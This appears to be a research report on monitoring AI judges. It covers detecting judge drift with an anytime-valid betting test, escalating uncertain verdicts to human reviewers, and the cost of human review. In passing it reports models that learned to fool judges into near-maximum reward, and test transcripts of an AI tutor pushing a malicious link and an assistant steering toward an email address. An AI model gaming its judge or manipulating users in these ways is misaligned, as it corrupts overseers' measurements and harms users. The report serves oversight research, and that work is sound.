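A developer who has measured a judge's error rate or set a confidence threshold knows how well the judge matched people at the time of the test. Judge drift occurs when the gap between the judge's verdicts and the human standard later grows. The cause may be a change in the judge, in the reasoning it grades, or in what people consider acceptable. A test that detects one of these changes can miss the others.

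### Three causes of drift

Many developers use a judge through a company's online service, and the company may replace the underlying model without notice. Someone may also edit the judge's instructions. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a Gemini model grade about 1,500 summaries twice, the second time with instructions to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 26 percent of its overall scores stayed the same.

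The reasoning a judge scores can also change while the judge stays the same. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that most step judges were trained on tidy, step-by-step solutions. Newer reasoning models first write long thinking traces in which they try alternatives and revise earlier assumptions. The researchers had four step judges each pick the best 1,000 of 59,000 such traces, then trained a model on each selection. One judge's selection gave worse results than a random one on all four tests, and no judge's selection beat a human-curated set. The largest judge's selection gave slightly better results on three of the tests when the judge scored only the tidy solution at the end of each trace.

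A step judge used in reinforcement learning has this problem throughout training. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Correctness* that training directly on a step judge's scores is unstable for this reason.

The third cause is a change in the human standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic graders for a model that picked out names from tweets. Two first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Several also added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. One admitted to marking two outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

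Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They suspect that more practice would not end it, because people work out their criteria in response to the outputs they see. Their sessions lasted about an hour, so this remains a conjecture. Criteria for whether a line of algebra is correct leave little room for drift, but other criteria for reasoning steps leave more. For example, reviewers may not decide whether a proof can cite a theorem without proving it until they have read a few proofs that do.

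### A running bet on whether the judge has changed

Li's method tests for the first cause with an anchor set, human-labelled items whose grades the developer freezes before monitoring starts. At a fixed interval, such as after every fifth new item, the current judge regrades one anchor drawn at random. Each regrading gives a gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. The gap is 0.5 when the two agree and higher when the judge is more generous. The baseline, q₀, is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always too generous therefore raises no alarm unless it changes.

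The developer then places an imaginary bet that the judge has become more lenient. The bet starts with a wealth of 1, and each regrading multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(g − q₀).

A second bet, that the judge has become harsher, multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q₀ − g) after each regrading. The stake λ can depend only on earlier regradings, and it is capped so that the wealth can't fall below zero. Li raises the stake when past gaps have been consistently above or consistently below the baseline.

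Suppose verdicts are accept-or-reject and every anchor is a step that people reject. The judge in the running example accepts a third of such steps. An acceptance gives a gap of 1 and a rejection gives 0.5, so the baseline is 2/3. With the stake fixed at 1.2, each acceptance multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each rejection multiplies it by 0.8.

| Regrading | Judge's verdict on a bad step | Multiplier | Wealth |
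|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Accepts | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Accepts | 1.4 | 1.57 |
| 4 | Rejects | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Accepts | 1.4 | 1.76 |
| 6 | Accepts | 1.4 | 2.46 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is (1/3 × 1.4) + (2/3 × 0.8) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the judge now accepts 60 percent of bad steps, the average multiplier is 1.16, and the wealth typically reaches 20 in just under 30 regradings. If it accepts 50 percent, reaching 20 typically takes about 55 regradings.

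Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps false alarms rare, because a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting there. Suppose 1,000 people each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Because the bet is fair, they hold about 1,000 between them however long they play, so no more than about 50 of them can hold 20 each. With two bets, one for leniency and one for harshness, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent. This limit covers the whole run, so the developer can check the wealth after every regrading and act on it at any time. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

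When a developer keeps repeating an ordinary significance test, the chance of a false alarm rises above the limit set for the test. Li tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice of running a z-test on the most recent gaps after each regrading. Among runs in which nothing changed, the z-test raised false alarms in 75 percent and the betting method in 3 percent.

Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older way of detecting changes, after calibrating it on 60 extra runs without drift. It kept false alarms to 8 percent on chatbot answers but caught a real change of judge model in only 8 percent of runs.

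### Telling a changed judge from a worse model

When scores fall, either the model has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li runs another set of bets, on the judge's scores for new items, that gains wealth when quality seems to drop. The graded model can't affect the judge's grades on the anchors, so if only the quality bets raise an alarm, the rule attributes the drop to the model. If the anchor bets raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm, the rule attributes it to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, which can set off the quality alarm before the anchor alarm.

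The tests replayed stored scores for two sets of human-rated text, chatbot answers and summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after item 300. In the main setup, the judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

For the first test, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash to simulate a provider silently changing the model. The new judge gave higher scores on most rating scales, with average increases of at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors raised an alarm in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 alarms on chatbot answers probably came before the switch, since another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97 percent. The rule never attributed the change to the model being evaluated, but this was an easy test of attribution because a judge that gives higher scores can't set off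 an alarm for falling quality.

The strict instructions were a harder test because they lowered the scores of new items. In half of the 120 runs on chatbot answers, the quality of the graded system also dropped. The rule attributed the drift to the judge in 91 of these 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 110 with a waiting period of 300. On summaries, where the strict instructions lowered scores more, it attributed the drift to the judge in all 120 runs with the 300-item waiting period.

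Li counts all of these as correct, even when the system had also become worse. The rule therefore left a real drop in quality unreported in 53 of the 110 runs. Li advises distrusting the quality alarm until people have re-established the judge's baseline.

In reinforcement learning, a rising reward is more worrying than a falling one, but Li's quality bets test only for drops. A version that tested for rises would still not distinguish a model that reasons better from one that has learned to fool the judge, because the anchors stay the same in both cases.

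### How many anchors, and how long until an alarm

Li repeated the switch between Gemini models with smaller anchor sets and longer intervals. Each delay is the median number of new items between the switch and the alarm, counting only runs that raised an alarm.

| Anchors | Items between regradings | Alarms, chatbot answers | Delay | Alarms, summaries | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4 of 60 | 660 | 4 of 60 | 810 |
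| 150 | 8 | 37 of 60 | 652 | 23 of 60 | 516 |
| 200 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 498 | 50 of 60 | 555 |

Larger changes took less time to detect. With 200 anchors, the strict instructions triggered an alarm after a median of 370 chatbot answers or 205 summaries, compared with 120 answers or 140 summaries for an artificial drop of 0.25 in every score.

Li enlarged the anchor set and shortened the regrading interval together, so these results don't show that a developer needs 200 human-labelled anchors. The interval probably mattered a great deal, because the judge did only 45 regradings after the switch at one every 20 items, compared with 180 at one every five. People label each anchor once, and regrading needs no further human work, so 50 anchors with frequent regrading might give much of the benefit with less human labelling. However, a small set is more likely to miss a change that affects only some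 kinds of step.

At one minute per step, people could label 200 random anchors in about 3.3 hours. Finding 200 bad steps would take about 25 hours, because only 13.5 percent of steps in the running example are bad and people would have to check about 1,480 of them. In a training run with 5,120 steps per update, the judge could regrade all 200 anchors at every update using about 4 percent more computation.

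The bets follow the average gap, which can hide changes that cancel out. When Li switched models, the average correctness score for chatbot answers moved by less than 0.01, although 30 percent of individual scores changed. For a step judge, newly accepted bad steps could offset newly rejected good ones. Separate bets for good and bad steps would prevent this, but they increase the number of bets from two to four. This raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 40, which adds only about six regradings in the example where the judge accepts 60 percent of bad steps.

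### When the reasoning changes and the judge does not

Frozen anchors can't reveal a change in the items being judged, because the same judge gives the anchors the same grades, apart from random variation, even if the model under training has started to write differently.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this kind of drift with AI judges that rated online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. People had already rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers arranged 500 conversation turns in a sequence and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The published figures imply that the average error of an unmodified GPT-5.4-nano judge rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75 points on one type of sequence and fell from about 0.85 to about 0.6 on another. The judge and the human score for each turn stayed the same, so anchors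 from the first part of either sequence would have shown no change.

During training, a model can also learn to produce outputs that the judge overrates. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges that agreed closely with a stronger AI judge on a fixed test set, then trained models on those judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the models eventually earned almost the highest possible reward while the stronger judge's scores fell. Repeating the fixed test would not have revealed the problem, because neither the judges nor the test items had changed.

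Such drift is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key throughout a 100-step training run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The model was small, the run was short and the key covered only final answers, so this is only weak evidence that a judge of reasoning steps would stay stable over a long run.

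To detect a change in the items, people have to grade a fresh random sample of the model's current output. In the running example, 5 percent of accepted steps are bad, and a developer could use the betting method again to bet that this share has risen. Each bad step in the sample multiplies the wealth by 3, and each good one multiplies it by about 0.895, so the bet is fair if the share is still 5 percent. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 10 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 10 percent.

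If the share of bad steps has risen to 15 percent, the alarm comes after about 40 checks on average. If it has risen to only 10 percent, the alarm takes about 125 checks even with the best stake. The steps should come from different solutions, because errors that cluster would make the bet unfair. This requires extra reading, so 40 checks could take about seven hours. At an audit rate of 1 percent and 5,120 steps per update, a rise to 15 percent would usually show within an update or two.

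### When the people change

Fresh samples have their own weakness, because reviewers who become stricter will disagree with the judge more often even if neither the judge nor the model's reasoning has changed.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds without the participants' knowledge. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. But individuals rated it inconsistently. The intraclass correlation between their two ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency, and a person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Despite its title, the study is better evidence of unreliable ratings than of a changing standard.

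Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. Ratings of the AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the repeated, unchanged idea rose too, so the evaluator could not be credited with the whole increase. After subtracting the repeated idea's rise, the estimated change was slightly below zero, though too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

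A change of reviewers can also look like drift. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Depending on the quality being rated, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A developer who switched from the experts to the crowdworkers would see agreement fall sharply, even with the same judge and the same summaries.

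Random answers from the crowdworkers can't explain the difference, because each one's ratings had a correlation of over 0.6 with the rest of the group's. The judge's ratings also predicted the crowdworkers' ratings at least as well as the experts' did. But the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so the crowdworkers may have been rating something other than the summary's quality. The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round. Narayanan is right that an agreement rate depends on both the judge and the people it is compared with, but this one dataset doesn't show that replacing some trained reviewers with others would cause such a large gap.

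A developer can test whether the human standard has changed by mixing old anchors into the reviewers' normal work without showing them the earlier grades. This test, together with the judge's regrading and the fresh samples, helps separate the three causes.

| What changed | Judge's grades on old anchors | Reviewers' grades on old anchors | Judge's agreement with reviewers on new steps |
|---|---|---|---|
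| The judge | Change | Stay the same | Usually changes |
| The reasoning | Stay the same | Stay the same | Changes |
| The people | Stay the same | Change | Usually changes |

Reviewers are inconsistent, so the developer should compare their average over many anchors. Fifty anchors take less than an hour at one minute each. If the group of reviewers has changed, the old and new groups should both grade some of the same steps.

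### After an alarm

The developer should first pause training, or at least stop using the suspect verdicts as rewards, because each further update may reinforce bad steps. With a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, at most about one run in ten will be paused unnecessarily, compared with most runs under the repeated z-test.

If the judge has changed, the developer can return to the earlier version where the provider still offers it. The alarm doesn't show when the change happened, and in Li's test with the Gemini models it came about 500 items late. The developer therefore needs stored copies of the steps and verdicts to let a trusted judge regrade everything since the anchors last looked normal. Regrading doesn't undo any training on the wrong rewards, so the developer also has to go back to a copy of the trained model from before the change and repeat the training.

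If the reasoning has changed, people need to label some of the new steps, and the developer has to recalibrate the judge on those labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a learned grader of written critiques became inaccurate as the model's outputs shifted, so the researchers kept updating it during training.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested when to recalibrate a judge by rewriting its instructions either on a schedule or whenever its average error over recent cases exceeded a limit. With the most responsive limit, based on the last 20 cases, one method's overall error was 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. Seven of eight such settings did at least as well as the schedule. But the system immediately received a human score for every case, which no developer could pay for across millions of steps. Twenty checks are also too few for a step judge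 that is wrong 5 percent of the time, because they would contain only one error on average.

Recalibration can make a judge worse on new cases. On one type of sequence, a judge's instructions were rewritten to suit earlier cases. After the mix of cases changed, its error was more than twice that of the unmodified judge, even after another scheduled rewrite, though it was lower again by the end. Developers should therefore test a recalibrated judge on fresh labels before using it, and keep the old one. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a product whose operators check about 300 new items a week, review each new rubric by hand and keep the previous one in case they need to restore it.

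If the reviewers' standards have changed, retraining the judge immediately would teach it a standard that nobody has agreed on. The reviewers first need to settle the disputed rule and write it down, then regrade the anchors. The developer can then calculate a new baseline and restart the bets. Labels from before the change need the same review before anyone combines them with new ones, or the judge will learn from two standards.

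## Experiments in which people took over the uncertain cases

Confidence thresholds and disagreements between judges are both used to send difficult cases to a person, which doesn't help if the person grades them worse than the AI judge does. In two large experiments, people took over the cases on which an AI was least confident. Overall accuracy rose clearly in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second.

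### When escalation helps

Escalation leaves the judge's confident verdicts alone, so it can change overall accuracy only through the cases that people receive:

gain = share of cases escalated × (people's accuracy on those cases − judge's accuracy on them).

People who are less accurate than the judge overall can still help if they are more accurate on the escalated cases. Suppose a developer escalates 20,000 of the 200,000 step verdicts in the running example, and the judge is right on 70 percent of them. If people are right on 85 percent, escalation produces 3,000 more correct verdicts and raises overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The review takes about 333 hours at one minute per verdict. If people are right on only 65 percent, the same amount of review adds 1,000 errors.

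The formula counts false acceptances and false rejections alike, so a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards should also track false acceptances separately.

### A clear gain on fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested escalation at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

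The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web, select quotations and reason from them to a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The judge's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached that verdict. The human reviewers were 475 online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill. An average of 5.5 of them rated each sentence.

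The AI was right on 87.7 percent of sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6 percent. An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7 percent, still below the AI. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the workers were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

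These figures fit the formula. The 280 sentences were 14.6 percent of the total and people were 10.8 points more accurate on them, so the formula gives a gain of 1.6 points. If people had graded every sentence, accuracy would have fallen by 7.1 points.

The gain required a lot of human work. At the workers' average pace of 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences would take about 61 hours. The workers' ratings gave only about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI, so each additional correct verdict took about two hours of work, or more if uncertain sentences take longer than average to rate.

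It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 for giving some of the best results on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

### What reviewers should see

A judge that escalates a case has usually produced a verdict, with reasons and perhaps a confidence score. Jain and colleagues tested whether reviewers should see any of this. They compared one group of unassisted workers with nine groups that each saw a different selection of the AI's output. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the ten groups.

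| What workers saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The other figures in that row imply the 45 percent, which was not itself published. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The second effect is over-reliance, meaning that people follow bad advice in cases they would have got right alone. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent it. Workers who saw only the verdict and the confidence score also relied on the AI too much, although they had read warnings that it could be wrong.

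Search results combined with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made almost no difference. The combination helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI can find useful sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them.

One group saw a simple debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These workers showed no over-reliance, but they also gained nothing when the AI was right, and their accuracy was the lowest of all the groups, at 64.9 percent. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it.

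Offering more money for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some workers double pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted workers when the AI was wrong. All forms of help also slowed people down.

### How practice changed the benefit

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the version with search results and quotations again, this time with 264 workers. The workers' majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the uncertain sentences, 24 percentage points more than the AI, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

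The rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent cannot be attributed entirely to the evidence, because the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, unassisted workers from the same pool were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, compared with 75.1 percent in the first round. Their majority votes on the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 90.3 percent, and those of workers who also saw the evidence brought it to 90.5 percent. Practice alone could therefore explain about half of the two-point rise, although better workers may also have been more likely to return.

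In the same later round, workers who saw the full display, including the AI's confidence, were right on 70.0 percent of the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1 percent for unassisted workers. Among the less practised workers, this display had made no significant difference overall. A developer who tests a review screen on new reviewers therefore has to test it again once they are experienced.

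### Almost no gain on a wider set of tasks

Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers on the fact-checking study, also directed the second experiment. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included factual questions, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. For three of the sources, the reviewer read transcripts and had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, and 420 online workers supplied the unassisted human answers.

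The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3 percent of them. They used 40 percent of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of these and the human majority on 49.9 percent. The best rule for combining the two was right on 69.3 percent, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

That gain is four more correct answers, three on factual questions and one on science. The researchers estimate that their test had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain could easily be zero. They had planned for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking study, but setting the thresholds used up many of them.

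The AI was wrong and the human majority was right on 8.9 percent of items, so a perfect rule for choosing which cases to give people would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. But the accuracy figures imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28 percent of items, so a rule that often picks the wrong cases quickly loses more accuracy than it gains.

The AI's low confidence was a poor guide to which cases people should take over. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and the human majority 35.2 percent, so sending them all to people would have produced three fewer correct answers. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or the human majority had it would have raised accuracy to 53.3 percent.

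### Help that worked mainly when the AI was right

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the items the AI was least confident about. In one, workers saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into subtasks and answered those it was confident about. Workers answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. The table gives individual accuracy.

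| Help | AI was right (46 items) | AI was wrong (76 items) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| AI's two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised workers' accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. Their accuracy also rose by 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, but that could be chance. Overall, workers who saw two answers were only 0.6 points more accurate than the AI, so by the formula there was almost nothing to gain from sending them the cases.

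When the AI was wrong, 61 percent of workers still adopted one of its suggestions. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it was milder than in the fact-checking study, where seeing the AI's verdict made people less accurate on such cases. In this study, the advice didn't help workers catch the AI's errors, but it didn't make them worse on average.

The subtask results matter more for step grading because they show what can happen when a system escalates parts of a problem. The AI produced about nine subtasks per question and sent a fifth of them to people. On some graduate-level science questions, its confidence was at least 90 percent for every subtask, so people saw none of them, but the final answers were wrong.

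The subtask method got all 17 items wrong on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI using the subtask method split this into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A step judge could fail in a similar way if it checks each line of a solution and nobody checks whether the solution addresses the problem.

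### Why the results differ

| | Fact-checking | Eight kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI accuracy, least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority, least confident items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from escalation | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

People trailed the AI by 7 points on fact-checking and by 19 points on the wider set. With a gap that large, they are less likely to outperform the AI on any group of cases that a rule can pick out. Part of the gap comes from having online workers answer graduate-level physics and chemistry questions. Xu and colleagues note that experts might have produced a very different result.

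The confidence signal was also weaker where it was needed most. Across all the tasks, the best measure gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 81 percent of the time, though some of that may reflect the difference between easy and hard sources. On the transcripts, the figure was about 50 percent for every measure the researchers tried, which is no better than chance. The transcripts included the two sources where people's errors overlapped least with the AI's. For example, people noticed an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. People could have corrected many of the AI's errors there, but its confidence could not be used to find them.

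Even a signal that finds the judge's errors perfectly is not enough if people make the same errors. On the hardest academic questions, the AI was right 19.3 percent of the time and the human majority 12.5 percent, so most escalated cases would have stayed wrong. A better rule would escalate cases where people are likely to do better than the judge. In one set of factual questions, all 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single lookup, while the AI was better at questions that required combining several facts. A developer could use such patterns to choose which cases to escalate, but nobody has tested this on new items.

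The number of possible answers probably matters too. When an AI choosing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" is very unsure, it is right only a little more than half the time, so a person with modest skill can beat it. On questions with up to 11 options or a free-text answer, an AI that is right 38 percent of the time can still be right far more often than a layperson. Step verdicts usually have two options, so they are more like the fact-checking task in this respect.

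Both studies used AI judges that are now much weaker than the best models. Stronger judges would probably leave fewer cases where ordinary reviewers could improve on the AI's judgment.

Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit working on combining human and AI judgment. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), Sampura has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million. It plans to build a judge that might ask a person when its AI part is unsure, and to publish a leaderboard comparing such hybrids with AI-only judges and human reviewers. Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, told Bloomberg that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

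### People checking reasoning steps

People did not grade steps in a chain of reasoning in either study, and neither study used the combined verdicts to train a model. In other trials, people have checked reasoning, but no AI judge passed them its uncertain verdicts.

The nearest experiment is in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In it, 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, and the students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Students who read the solutions as plain text found the wrong step 66.1 percent of the time. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram found it 85.2 percent of the time and were no slower.

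The students' accuracy in judging whole solutions is less informative. It ranged from 73.5 percent with plain text to 85.6 percent with the diagram, but a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90 percent.

The 19-point difference in finding the wrong step suggests that how reasoning is presented could matter a great deal for escalation. If a developer escalated a tenth of verdicts and reviewers improved by 19 points on those, overall accuracy would rise by 1.9 points, more than the gain from unassisted reviewers in the fact-checking study. But these were short problems with planted errors, and a model's own mistakes in advanced mathematics may be much harder to see in any format. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which participants corrected an AI's solutions to word problems at the step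 where they saw a mistake.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people with a background in olympiad mathematics graded more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. After several hundred proofs, the graders began to see an AI summary that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. They agreed with that AI's own verdicts about as often as before, which suggests that the summaries didn't simply pull them towards its view. This fits the finding that reviewers should see material to check and no verdict, but the researchers didn't assign summaries at random or measure the improvement in accuracy.

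The same project suggests that experts have only a small advantage over the AI. When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time, and most disagreements arose because one had overlooked an error. GPT-5 matched the human labels 90.8 percent of the time, so it predicted an expert's verdict about as well as another expert did. Escalation would help only if experts were more accurate than the AI on the proofs where it was unsure, which Dekoninck and colleagues did not test.

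Some tools mark suspicious steps for a person to check. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found 80 percent of the faulty sentences in 13 long chains of reasoning, but only 31 percent of the sentences it marked were faulty, so a reviewer would have to check about three to find one real error. Sixteen people tried the system in interviews, which is too few to show how accurately reviewers would tell real errors from false alarms.

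*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a grader's later decisions on a proof depend on how they interpreted or forgave earlier errors. A reviewer who receives one escalated step doesn't know how the judge treated the steps before it, and may apply a different standard. Showing the reviewer the judge's earlier verdicts would solve that problem but could lead the reviewer to rely too much on the judge.

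No published trial appears to have had people grade the steps an AI judge was unsure about and measured whether accuracy rose. A developer can run a small trial before paying for escalation at scale. Ordinary reviewers would grade 300 escalated steps without seeing the judge's verdicts, and three experts would independently grade the same steps. The developer could then compare both the reviewers and the judge against the experts' grades.

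At one minute per verdict, this takes 20 hours. It takes about 210 hours if the steps come from different 20-step solutions and reading an earlier step takes as long as grading one. The fact-checking study established a human advantage of 10.8 points with 280 uncertain sentences, but it used several ratings per sentence. Detecting a smaller advantage, or using a single reviewer per step, would require a larger test.

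## How much effort makes a human review more than a formality

Most calculations so far treat the reviewer's verdict as the human standard. But reviewers miss errors, and one who upholds every verdict produces the same record as a careful reviewer checking a perfect judge. A developer can tell them apart with two measures. The detection rate is the share of bad steps under review that the reviewer identifies. The correction rate is the share of the judge's wrong verdicts, including false rejections, that the reviewer changes. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who upholds everything.

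### What weak review does to an audit

If a share q of accepted steps is bad and reviewers catch a share d of the bad ones they check, the chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − dq)ⁿ. When the checks find nothing, the 95 percent upper limit on q is therefore about 3/(dn), so a lower detection rate has the same effect as a smaller sample.

| Detection rate | Limit on bad steps after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 1% limit |
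|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 375 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 1,000 |

The share of verdicts that reviewers overturn can look right even when they make many mistakes. In the running example, 5 percent of accepted steps are bad. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of those and wrongly reject 2 percent of the good steps would overturn 4.9 percent of acceptances, almost the true error rate. Yet they would miss 40 percent of the bad steps, and nearly four in ten of the verdicts they overturned would have been right.

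Some reviewers of AI output do much worse than 60 percent. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. That implies a correction rate of about 25 to 35 percent, although 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

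Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Errors were common in those notes, and a misheard word is probably easier to notice than plausible but wrong advice.

### What careful step-checking costs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best record of how much effort it takes to check difficult reasoning. Its 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, checked AI-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. One person graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators had to confirm that every theorem a step relied on applied, and to work through any argument that the solution skipped as "similar" to an earlier one.

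Grading and reviewing 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, took over 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. The first grading averaged 90 minutes per solution and the review averaged 63. The table compares these rates with the one minute per step in the running example.

| | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per step | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| *Hard2Verify*, first grading only | 48 hours | 484 hours |
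| *Hard2Verify*, grading and review | 81 hours | 806 hours |
| The same, with each step from a different solution | 415 hours | 4,150 hours |

The last row assumes that reading an earlier step takes as long as grading it. At 16 minutes per step, one person would need about 27 years to review all 200,000 verdicts in the running example, or about 20 months at one minute per step. School algebra takes far less time to grade than olympiad proofs, so a developer should time a pilot on its own problems before setting an audit rate.

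The annotators found many errors that AI judges missed. GPT-5, the best of the 29 judges in the test, accepted 21 percent of the bad steps, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted 63 percent. In one proof, the annotators noticed that an argument by cases left out a case, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. Repeated review makes such labels more reliable, but it doesn't show how many errors were missed in all the rounds. The annotators could also consult language models, so their labels are not entirely independent of AI.

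### Why rare errors are easy to miss

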